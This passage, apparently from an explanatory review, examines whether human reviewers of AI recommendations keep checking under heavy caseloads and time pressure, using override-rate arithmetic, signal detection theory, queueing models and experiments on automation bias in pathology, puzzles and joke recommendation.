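# Whether human reviewers still check AI recommendations under heavy caseloads

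## What it means to check a recommendation, and how checking is measured

In human review of AI recommendations, an algorithm or AI system proposes a decision on a case, and a person, the *reviewer*, accepts or rejects the proposal before it takes effect. Judges do this when they are given a risk score before setting bail, doctors when prescribing software warns of a drug interaction, insurers when a model suggests paying or denying a claim, and software teams when an AI agent submits code for approval. This is usually called having a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system proposes. The *recommendation* is the system's proposal on one case, which includes a risk score if policy ties the score to an action.

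Organisations often adopt AI recommendation systems because they have more cases than people can study, but reviewers can catch the system's mistakes only by studying cases. Studies disagree about how heavy caseloads affect checking. Some find that busy reviewers follow the system more, some find no effect, and in some settings busy reviewers dismiss its recommendations. Interpreting these studies takes some definitions and a little arithmetic, because the easiest figure to collect, how often reviewers disagree with the system, is very weak evidence of whether they are checking.

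### One review from start to finish

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and illustrates it with radiology. Software highlights a suspect region on a head scan and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. The radiologist may open the images and form a view, or only glance at the score. If she thinks the output is wrong and puts the patient at risk, she overrides it and changes the report; otherwise the software's version stands.

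An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation. Acceptance is harder to interpret, because a radiologist who studied the scan and agreed leaves the same record as one who never opened it. *Deference* means accepting a recommendation because the system made it, with little or no independent checking. This can be harmless, even sensible, when the system is nearly always right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag, even though the evidence could have exposed the error.

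### What a meaningful check needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective human oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change something, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (which a person too exhausted or bored to pay attention lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a condition because they think it makes the other conditions easier to meet. In daily work, the reviewer needs access to the evidence behind the recommendation, time to read it, the skill to judge it, the authority to disagree, and a real chance that disagreeing will change a wrong outcome.

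A reviewer's authority to change a recommendation can exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had the formal right to change the category. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, advisers had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button. Review can also make no difference if it comes too late, which is why draft UK guidance, as the law firm Burges Salmon summarises it, asks for review while the decision can still change.

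Pressure at work can also weaken a reviewer's intention to check. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Employees in theory had the power to stop a wrong notice, but the EDPS reports that many passed notices along without proper review, under performance targets that favoured volume over accuracy.

How long a check should take depends on the case. Judging whether a photograph shows an offence takes longer than confirming that it shows a person driving. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a check as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 18% of errors in one minute, 63% in five and 86% in ten. Each extra minute of checking yields fewer errors than the one before, so the right amount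 of checking depends on how much harm a missed error does. Lijo's worked example assumes that a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work, while repairing one on the spot takes ten. Under those assumptions, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong.

For a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the same formula gives a review time of just under nine minutes a case. Reviewing a thousand cases would then take about 148 hours, close to four working weeks, and would catch a little over 40 of the 50 errors. At one minute a case, the reviewer would catch about nine. The curve is an assumption, and real reviewers may not follow it. Lijo's experiment used an AI reviewer to check figures in AI-written briefs. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and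 let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This supports the link between effort and missed errors, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

### Why the override rate proves little

The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, rightly or wrongly. The *error detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that they override. A *needless override* is an override of a recommendation that was right.

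Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each review the full set and override 60 recommendations, a rate of 6%. The sharp reviewer catches 40 of the 50 errors and reverses 20 correct recommendations. She leaves 30 wrong decisions, 10 that she missed and 20 that she introduced. The weak reviewer catches 5 errors and reverses 55 correct recommendations. He leaves 100 wrong decisions, 45 that he missed and 55 that he introduced, which is twice as many as if he had accepted every recommendation. If he had chosen his 60 overrides at random, he would have caught three errors on average and left 104 wrong decisions, so he did barely better than chance.

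A dashboard that tracks only overrides cannot distinguish these two reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, proposes a better indicator, which compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The framework is surely right that someone who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing, but both reviewers here would pass, since each has an override rate of 6% and the machine's error rate is 5%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate need not mean desirable oversight and calls for case-by-case reading alongside the metrics. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists error detection rate and override frequency as separate examples of performance indicators.

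Health researchers encountered this problem when studying software warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to assess both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate. Xie, Liu and He (2026) point out in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that an override may be a sound clinical decision, or a response to a duplicate message or a known exception.

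A reviewer who rejects every recommendation has an error detection rate of 100%, so the rate should be reported alongside the number of correct recommendations the reviewer rejected. Both measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and often nobody does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that picks candidates for job interviews. The software's provider may define fairness by minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether the employer's reviewer must adopt that standard, and without an agreed standard nobody can say that the reviewer made an error.

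One way around this is to plant known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewer finds. That takes effort and has to be repeated in each setting. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the resulting dilemma for regulators, who can use checklists that are simple but may not work, or empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

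### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer might miss an error because wrong and right recommendations look alike to them, or because they demand a lot of evidence before overriding one. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study perception, separates these two reasons. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the framework to people who oversee AI.

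Imagine that each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong the recommendation looks. Right recommendations produce a bell curve of such impressions, and wrong ones produce a second curve of the same width, shifted upward. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression passes some threshold. A *hit* is a wrong recommendation overridden, and a *false alarm* is a needless override. The hit rate is therefore the error detection rate, and the false alarm rate is needless overrides divided by all right recommendations. Then:

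sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and a d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer leans towards accepting recommendations and negative when the reviewer leans towards overriding them.

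The sharp reviewer's hit rate is 40/50, or 0.80, and her false alarm rate is 20/950, or 0.021. That gives d′ = 0.84 + 2.03 = 2.87 and c = 0.60. The weak reviewer's rates are 0.10 and 0.058, which give d′ = −1.28 + 1.57 = 0.29 and c = 1.43.

The weak reviewer does worse than no review because he overrides too often given how rare errors are. The best threshold for overriding depends on how common errors are, as in the model that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with automated aids. With 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, and both kinds of mistake equally serious, a reviewer minimises wrong decisions by overriding only when the impression is at least 19 times more likely to come from a wrong recommendation than from a right one. This puts the criterion at c = ln(19)/d′. For the sharp reviewer, that is 1.02,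 which is slightly more cautious than her current criterion and would leave about 24 wrong decisions. For the weak reviewer, it is about 10, which in practice means never overriding. If a missed error is far more serious than a needless override, both thresholds fall and more overriding is justified.

A heavy caseload could affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A reviewer who reads less of the file has less information for telling wrong recommendations from right ones, so sensitivity drops. A reviewer who reads just as well may still demand stronger evidence before disagreeing if each override requires a long form or a manager counts closed cases, and the criterion then rises. The table applies such changes to the sharp reviewer, on the same 1,000 cases. The changes are invented for illustration, and the counts are rounded.

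| Change under load | d′ | c | Overrides | Errors caught | Needless overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Criterion shifts towards accepting | 2.87 | 1.43 | 27 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Criterion shifts towards overriding | 2.87 | 0.00 | 118 | 46 | 72 | 76 |
| Sensitivity falls | 1.00 | 0.60 | 153 | 23 | 130 | 157 |
| Sensitivity falls, criterion shifts towards accepting | 1.00 | 1.43 | 35 | 9 | 26 | 67 |

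A drop from 60 overrides to around 30 could mean that only the criterion moved, or that sensitivity fell as well. In the first case, total errors barely change, though 25 of the machine's mistakes get through instead of 10. In the second, wrong decisions more than double. Readers can't tell which happened from a study that reports only overrides.

In experiments, the criterion c can shift without a significant change in sensitivity, d′. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in the UK judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A plain recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups.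 People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller did not vary load. They counted a hit when someone correctly spotted a theme, and cancer screening studies such as *The message matters* count a false alarm when someone reports a cancer that is not there. In these studies, d′ therefore measures how well people do the task and cannot be used to measure how well they catch the AI's errors.

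The formulas also can't be used for a reviewer who never overrides, since z is infinite at a rate of zero. Errors are usually scarce, which makes the detection rate hard to estimate precisely. Catching five errors out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

### Four kinds of load

"Busy" covers several conditions that studies often don't distinguish. *Caseload* is the number of cases a reviewer must decide in a given period. *Time pressure* is a limit that gives the reviewer less time for a case than they would choose to spend. *Queue length* is the number of cases waiting at a given moment. *Prompts per case* is the number of alerts, flags or recommendations the system raises on a single case.

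Any of these can occur without the others. A claims handler with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so if a file needs only five, her caseload is heavy but she is not under time pressure. A laboratory volunteer given ten seconds per question is under time pressure but has no queue. A doctor with one patient may get a dozen warnings on a single prescription. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that in nursing, documentation time, mental workload, alerts and the work of verifying automated output should be measured separately, because each has different causes and remedies.

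When arrivals double, managers can hire staff, extend hours, let the queue grow or cut the minutes per case, and only the last of these necessarily puts reviewers under time pressure. A correlation between caseload and overrides therefore does not show that time pressure caused the change in overrides. Busy days may also bring different cases. If a crowded emergency department sees sicker patients, and the software is wrong more often about sick patients, overrides will rise even if reviewers check the same way as before.

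### The default response

The *default response* is whichever response takes the reviewer the least effort, such as one click to approve or one click to dismiss. The hypothesis is that heavy caseloads push reviewers towards it. If it is right, busy reviewers will accept more recommendations when approval takes a click and an override takes a written justification. They will also dismiss more warnings when the warnings interrupt their work and can be cleared with a click, and doctors do dismiss many drug alerts.

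Gaube and colleagues count the time and mental effort of intervening among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible, and note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may hold back from overriding if they expect to have no good explanation for it, but they did not test this hypothesis, under heavy caseloads or otherwise.

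The idea could be wrong in several ways. Reviewers short of time might skim the routine cases and save their attention for the dangerous ones, so the overall override rate could stay flat while they still caught errors in the dangerous cases. They might work longer hours and check as before. Or heavy caseloads might make people trust machines more, which would lower override rates everywhere. A pull towards the default would instead lower override rates where it is easy to approve a recommendation and raise them where it is easy to dismiss one.

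## How a growing queue changes the time and care given to each case

Heavy caseloads push reviewers towards the default response only if the extra cases reduce the time for each review. Suppose eight reviewers each have six hours a day to read cases after meetings and breaks, or 2,880 minutes in total. They can spend an average of six minutes on each case if 480 arrive in a day, but only one minute if 2,880 arrive.

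On Lijo's search curve, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, a six-minute check finds 70% of errors and a one-minute check finds 18%. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the team misses about 7 errors a day at the lower caseload and about 118 at the higher one. The number it catches also rises, from 17 to 26, so a manager who counts only corrections would see an improvement.

### Why queues grow so fast near full capacity

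Dividing minutes by cases treats the work as if it arrived evenly. In practice cases come in clumps, so a queue forms even when reviewers have enough hours in total. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. The two Ms stand for "memoryless": the time since the last arrival gives no clue to when the next will come, and the time already spent on a review gives no clue to how much longer it will take. The 1 means a single reviewer. If λ is the average number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the average number the reviewer can finish in an hour of continuous work, the mean time a case spends in the system, waiting and review together, is

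W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs six minutes for each case can handle at most 10 cases an hour (μ = 10). The table shows the results as arrivals rise towards that limit.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Mean time in system | Mean number of cases in system | Minutes per case needed to restore 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 | 5.5 |
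| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 | 5.2 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 | 5.0 |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour, the mean time a case spends in the system quadruples from 30 minutes to 120. To get back to 30 minutes, the reviewer must be able to review 11.5 cases an hour, which means cutting each review from 6 minutes to about 5.2. Small cuts in review time save the most when the queue is longest. Cutting half a minute from each review reduces the mean time from 120 minutes to 43 at 9.5 arrivals an hour, but saves only nine minutes at 8 arrivals an hour.

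On Lijo's curve, cutting review time from 6 to 5.2 minutes lowers the error detection rate from 70% to 65%. Few dashboards will show the extra missed errors, so they are harder to notice than the shorter queue, which any dashboard will show.

Real review work often breaks the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes a steady average arrival rate, but cases may pile up overnight or come in batches. It also assumes that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be 63 minutes, not 120. It assumes a single reviewer, but eight people sharing one queue and just as busy would get cases through in about 19 minutes on average. The result is also a long-run average, and at 95% busy a queue that starts empty takes many working days to approach it. If arrivals exceed capacity, the queue never settles to an average. At 12 arrivals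 an hour against a capacity of 10, the backlog grows by about two cases an hour for as long as those rates hold.

Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal (2016), in *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates*, note that most capacity planning assumes people work at a constant speed, and that field researchers keep finding this assumption false. They show that managers who rely on it to set staffing can end up with too few or too many people, or swing between the two. This could happen to a review team if a manager times reviewers during a rush, finds that they take only five minutes a case, and plans the next year's staffing on that figure.

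### Speeding up, then slowing down

*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (KC and Terwiesch, 2009) is the standard field study of how workload changes speed. It covers about 17,000 trips by patient porters and the stays of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at one large US teaching hospital. When the porters' load rose by 20%, trips that averaged 13 minutes became about 3% faster. In the surgery unit, a 10% rise in the number of occupied beds went with stays about 20% shorter, or more than two days.

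The speed-up did not last. After four hours of unusually heavy work, the porters slowed down slightly. A load 0.1 above the expected level, on a scale where 1 means that every porter is busy, made trips about 0.9% longer. The effect was larger in the surgery unit, where a week with load one percentage point above normal added about six hours to a patient's stay. KC and Terwiesch suggest that tired staff make errors that have to be corrected, or order more tests because they find the discharge decision harder.

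The effects on patients also depended on how long the pressure lasted. Load during a patient's stay had no significant effect on deaths in hospital, but sustained overwork beforehand did. A week at ten points above normal was associated with a rise of roughly 2.2 percentage points in a death rate that averaged 6.8%, though anything from about 0.4 to 4 points would fit the data. Busy periods also led the unit to discharge patients early, which raised deaths in the following month by less than one in a thousand.

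It is unclear how far this evidence applies to review, because a shorter hospital stay is not the same as a quicker decision, and death is a coarse measure of whether staff took care. In the porters' case, the hospital timed every trip but had no data on how often porters took patients to the wrong place, so KC and Terwiesch could not test whether hurrying caused mistakes.

In other workplaces, a heavier load sometimes speeds up work and sometimes slows it down. Delasay and colleagues list speed-ups among toll collectors, telephone operators, restaurant waiters and bank staff who process loan applications. The toll collectors sped up partly because drivers had more time in the queue to find their money. Emergency departments sometimes slow down when they are crowded. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* (Berry Jaeker and Tucker, 2017) found, in two years of data from 203 California hospitals,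 that stays got longer as beds filled, until a tipping point after which hospitals began sending patients home early.

*Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020) comes closer to the question of checking because it examines the accuracy of decisions as well as their speed. It covers more than 350,000 visits to one emergency department, where physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. They made more errors when the department was congested. Physicians who were unsure could defer the decision by sending the patient to a separate unit for a second assessment. However, these physicians were deciding first-hand, without a machine's recommendation, which might have helped or misled them.

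Queues also change which cases people work on. In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) paid online workers to fill grocery orders of different sizes, which arrived on a fixed schedule. Just after a new order arrived, workers filled orders about 20% faster, adjusted for difficulty, and were more than twice as likely to pick an easy one. Workers who favoured easy orders made more errors, but doing easy orders first doesn't seem to have caused them. The link disappeared when Kagan compared each worker only with themselves, and error rates fell by about 30% when the software made everyone do easy orders first.

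Kagan then hid the queue from another 100 workers, who saw only the job in front of them. Over the whole session, their speed and accuracy were much the same as those of workers who could see the queue. Those who could see it apparently offset their burst of speed after each arrival by working more slowly in quiet spells. All the workers had the same total amount to do, so the results are evidence about moments of pressure, not about a permanently heavier caseload. For a review team, the preference for easy cases could matter more than the burst of speed if the AI is most often wrong on the hard cases left until last.

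### Trading accuracy against waiting

Reviewers can be right to hurry when the queue is long. A triage nurse who orders one more test may improve a diagnosis, but everyone behind that patient waits longer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) uses a mathematical model of this trade-off to show that when many people are waiting, it can be best to stop gathering information early, or even to decide without a test.

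In *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Kremer and de Véricourt (2022) had laboratory participants make diagnoses while more cases queued behind them. Participants could run more tests to improve accuracy, but testing lengthened the queue. When few cases were waiting, they stopped testing too soon, even though more tests would have caused little delay. When many were waiting, they tested for too long. They adjusted to congestion, but not enough, so they ended up with more diagnostic errors and more congestion than the best policy would have produced.

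Kremer and de Véricourt's participants checked more than they should have when they were busiest, which conflicts with the view that busy people simply stop checking. Participants with time to spare did not use it, so a lighter caseload may not be enough by itself to restore careful review. The benchmark for how much they should have checked depends on fixed prices for errors and delays, which the experimenters could set. Courts have no agreed way to weigh a wrongful detention against another day's wait for a hearing, so nobody can say in the same sense that a judge checks too much or too little. Participants also had no algorithm offering them an answer, which would have given them a much quicker way to shorten the queue.

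### An experiment with a queue and an algorithm

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) added that option. Their laboratory experiment is unusual because it varied both how fast cases arrived and how good the machine's advice was. It had roughly 400 participants, according to *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan article about the research.

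Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. Each customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, and the participant chose which of eight other jokes that customer would like best. Participants worked through five rounds of five minutes each. According to Snyder and colleagues' instructions for the high-load condition, customers arrived at random at an average of 7.5 a minute, or one every eight seconds, which is about 188 over the session. Anyone who needed 12 seconds per customer would serve 25 in a round and leave about a dozen in line. Customers came more slowly in the low-load condition.

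Some participants had a superior algorithm, some had an inferior one and some had none. The algorithm used the same four ratings that the participant could see and a database of other people's tastes. Clicking a button revealed and selected its recommendation, and a second click submitted it. Participants could change the selection before submitting.

Participants earned a small sum for each customer they served. The sum rose with the customer's rating of the joke and fell with the time since the customer had arrived, including time in line. In the worked example, a participant earned 16 cents for a customer who waited 23.5 seconds and gave a rating of 6.5. Participants earned nothing for customers still in line when a round ended.

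High load and a better algorithm each made participants more willing to use the algorithm's advice. Compared with people working alone, participants recommended better jokes with the superior algorithm and slightly worse ones with the inferior algorithm.

Participants would have earned more by working faster in every condition, but the algorithm reduced the time customers spent in the system only when load was high and the algorithm was superior. In the other conditions, participants with an algorithm were no faster than those without one. Many evidently stopped to think about the advice, which takes time. Participants with high load and the superior algorithm spent less time on each customer when they took its advice, and they got faster in later rounds as they increasingly followed it by default.

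The experiment's most important result for human review may be that the algorithm saved time only where people were giving up deliberation about its advice. An organisation that introduces recommendations to get through more cases, and also wants a person to consider each one, has two aims that conflicted in this experiment. Keppler makes a similar point in the University of Michigan's article, saying managers need to decide whether an algorithm is mainly for speed or for accuracy.

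It is less clear why load increased reliance. A longer line may make a one-click answer more attractive, which would support the idea of a pull towards the default response. But participants under high load also served more customers, so they had more chances to find out how good the algorithm was. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the research, reported that people relied on the algorithm very little overall, and that the effect of load grew over time as busy participants gained experience with it. Some of what looks like hurried deference may therefore have been justified trust. If experience explains the effect, rather than the appeal of a quick answer, a sudden rush should have very little effect on the behaviour of a reviewer who already knows the system well.

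### Why deference raised quality

It can seem odd that people did better work as they checked less. The arithmetic is simple, though. Suppose a person working alone is right a share H of the time, the algorithm is right a share A of the time, and the person adopts its answer unread in a share r of cases. If those cases are typical, the overall share of right answers is

Q = rA + (1 − r)H

When an algorithm is right more often than the person reviewing it, deferring to it more often raises the share of correct decisions. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, raising deference from 40% to 90% of cases increases that share from 84% to 89%. If the algorithm is right only 70% of the time, the same change lowers the share from 76% to 71%. These figures are invented, but the directions match what Snyder and colleagues found for their two algorithms.

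The gain comes entirely from replacing the person's judgement with the machine's. A person catches no errors in the cases they accept unread, so accepting cases this way can never raise Q above A. A reviewer who reads well can do better than the machine alone. In the earlier example, total deference would cut the weak reviewer's wrong decisions from 100 to 50 but raise the sharp reviewer's from 30 to 50. Whether a heavy caseload does harm by encouraging deference therefore depends on what the reviewer would have done with more time, and on whether the machine is as good as people believe. The participants with the inferior algorithm did worse because they used it.

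### From jokes to courts and clinics

Several features of the experiment make deference look better, or come more easily, than it would in a court or a hospital. The participants had almost nothing to add, because they saw the same four ratings as the algorithm, which also had a large database. A doctor can examine the patient and a judge can question the defendant, so both may have information the software lacks, and they don't use it when they accept a recommendation without checking it.

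Participants in the joke experiment also got immediate feedback. The screen showed the payoff from the last customer served, so they could learn within minutes whether the algorithm was any good. Professionals often wait months for an outcome or never learn it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' overview of the collection that included the joke experiment, describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people making high-stakes decisions can stay uncertain about a machine's quality indefinitely. If learning partly drove reliance in the joke task, reliance may grow more slowly where outcomes are hidden, or for worse reasons.

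The stakes in the experiment were also low, since a bad joke cost a few cents and harmed nobody. A reviewer who can send someone to jail might read more carefully despite the queue, or might follow the machine's advice for protection in case something goes wrong. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely. It also paid people directly for speed, which is closer to the incentives at an insurer with productivity bonuses or a welfare agency with volume targets, as in Robodebt, than to those of most judges. Its result is best read as evidence that load can increase deference when advice is one click away and delay costs the reviewer money. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to other settings.

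The same wish to save effort can also lead people away from a recommendation when doing nothing is the easiest response. The editors' overview describes research by Garcia and colleagues on hotel managers who receive price recommendations from an algorithm and can keep the current price with almost no effort. The managers changed prices too rarely and lost revenue as a result, even though they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Garcia and colleagues were not studying workload, so their result can't show that busier managers ignore more recommendations.

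## What time pressure does to deference

In Snyder and colleagues' joke experiment, a faster stream of customers also gave participants more practice with the algorithm, so it is hard to tell how much of their extra reliance came from hurry. Experiments that limit the time for each case avoid most of this problem, because hurried and unhurried people judge similar cases with the same AI. In these experiments, hurried people often give the AI's advice more weight, but they don't always follow more of its mistakes, and in some designs they follow its advice less.

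### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology experts the routine task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Just over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this percentage because some genetic tests give misleading results if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on many of the others.

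An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI support, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice and ended up on the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed right advice to the correct side. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI support, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often experts caught the AI's errors.

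Experts gave up right answers in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. Because these counts are small, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction, even if every estimate is treated as independent.

The overturned estimates may have been further off under time pressure. They missed the true percentage by 19.4 points on average without the countdown and by 27.8 points with it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, also reported that experts moved closer to the AI's figure in these cases when they faced the countdown. Both papers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 19 cases in each condition, and the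 errors vary so much that an eight-point gap could easily be chance.

The result for all the estimates together is firmer. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's estimate alone and "final" is the one with AI support. An expert who stays put scores 0 and one who adopts the AI's number scores 1. If the first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, a final estimate of 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

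Some of that rise may be noise, because the formula counts any change in an estimate as reliance. An expert who goes from 20% to 15%, away from the AI's 40%, still scores 0.17. Experts working alone were less accurate under time pressure, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6, so their answers might have varied more between rounds even without an AI. Time pressure doesn't seem to have affected experts' confidence when they had the AI's help. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another analysis of the experiment, their confidence averaged 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

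### Advice before or after the first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens by applying a page of if-then rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine earned half marks, so the AI's score was 70%.

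In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no clock, while others saw two timers, one for the session and one for the recommended minute per puzzle. One group saw the AI's advice with each puzzle, and another had to answer before seeing the advice. For a third group, each puzzle was randomly shown in one of these two formats or without advice. "Poor advice followed" is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

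| Group | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Poor advice followed, no clock | Poor advice followed, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

Time pressure clearly increased deference when the advice came first. People's error detection rate, the share of poor recommendations they rejected, fell from 59% to 41%. Their accuracy barely fell, however, while people without AI lost 15 points. Time pressure caused a smaller increase in following poor advice among people who had to commit to an answer first, and no increase in the mixed group. Everyone had the same puzzles and time limits, so the effect of time pressure depended on how people received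 the advice.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant increase in deference under time pressure. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, but people who had worked against the clock kept up their pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers do the same at work, a team may keep rushing after a busy period ends, though a 20-minute session is weak evidence for that.

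People also differed in how often they followed poor advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants at the midpoint on this measure, and those who followed poor advice more in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires predicted this tendency only marginally. Among hurried people in the mixed group, those who over-relied on the advice scored about 55% on hard puzzles when it came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory and the group had roughly 45 people before the split, but it suggests that making everyone answer first would slow careful reviewers for little gain in accuracy.

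### Experiments with weaker or opposite effects

Time pressure can also make people stick to their own view. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Participants usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider, but shortening the time for the first decision had no consistent effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, also describes people accepting AI recommendations more often when they had longer to decide.

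A tendency to choose the default response could explain both patterns. People who see the advice from the start save the most effort by copying it, while those who have already answered can save effort by keeping their answer. These experiments weren't designed to test that explanation, but if it is right, it matters in practice because many review systems show the recommendation first.

The newer experiments are mixed too. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people were averse to the less accurate advice if it came from an AI. Time pressure reduced that aversion but did not increase reliance on the more accurate AI. The reduced aversion isn't obviously harmful, since even the less accurate advice was right more often than not.

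Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They estimated that the tools saved 45% of the steps developers would have needed without AI under the one-hour limit, and 31% under the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours. But the usual measures of reliance, such as the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept, did not differ significantly between the groups. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used that assumption to validate the share of steps saved as a new measure, so their result doesn't independently test whether it does.

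There is less evidence on mental load than on deadlines. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) measured mental load during AI-assisted work but did not vary it. Higher load was associated with lower-quality output, but there was no sign that it changed the relationship between using AI content and quality. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which people took less advice when it was harder to process. In one, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI because reconciling its output with their own readings took too much effort.

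### Higher stakes

Pressure to be accurate might offset time pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024) at first reported something like this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and those with more money at stake made better use of the AI's advice without taking significantly longer.

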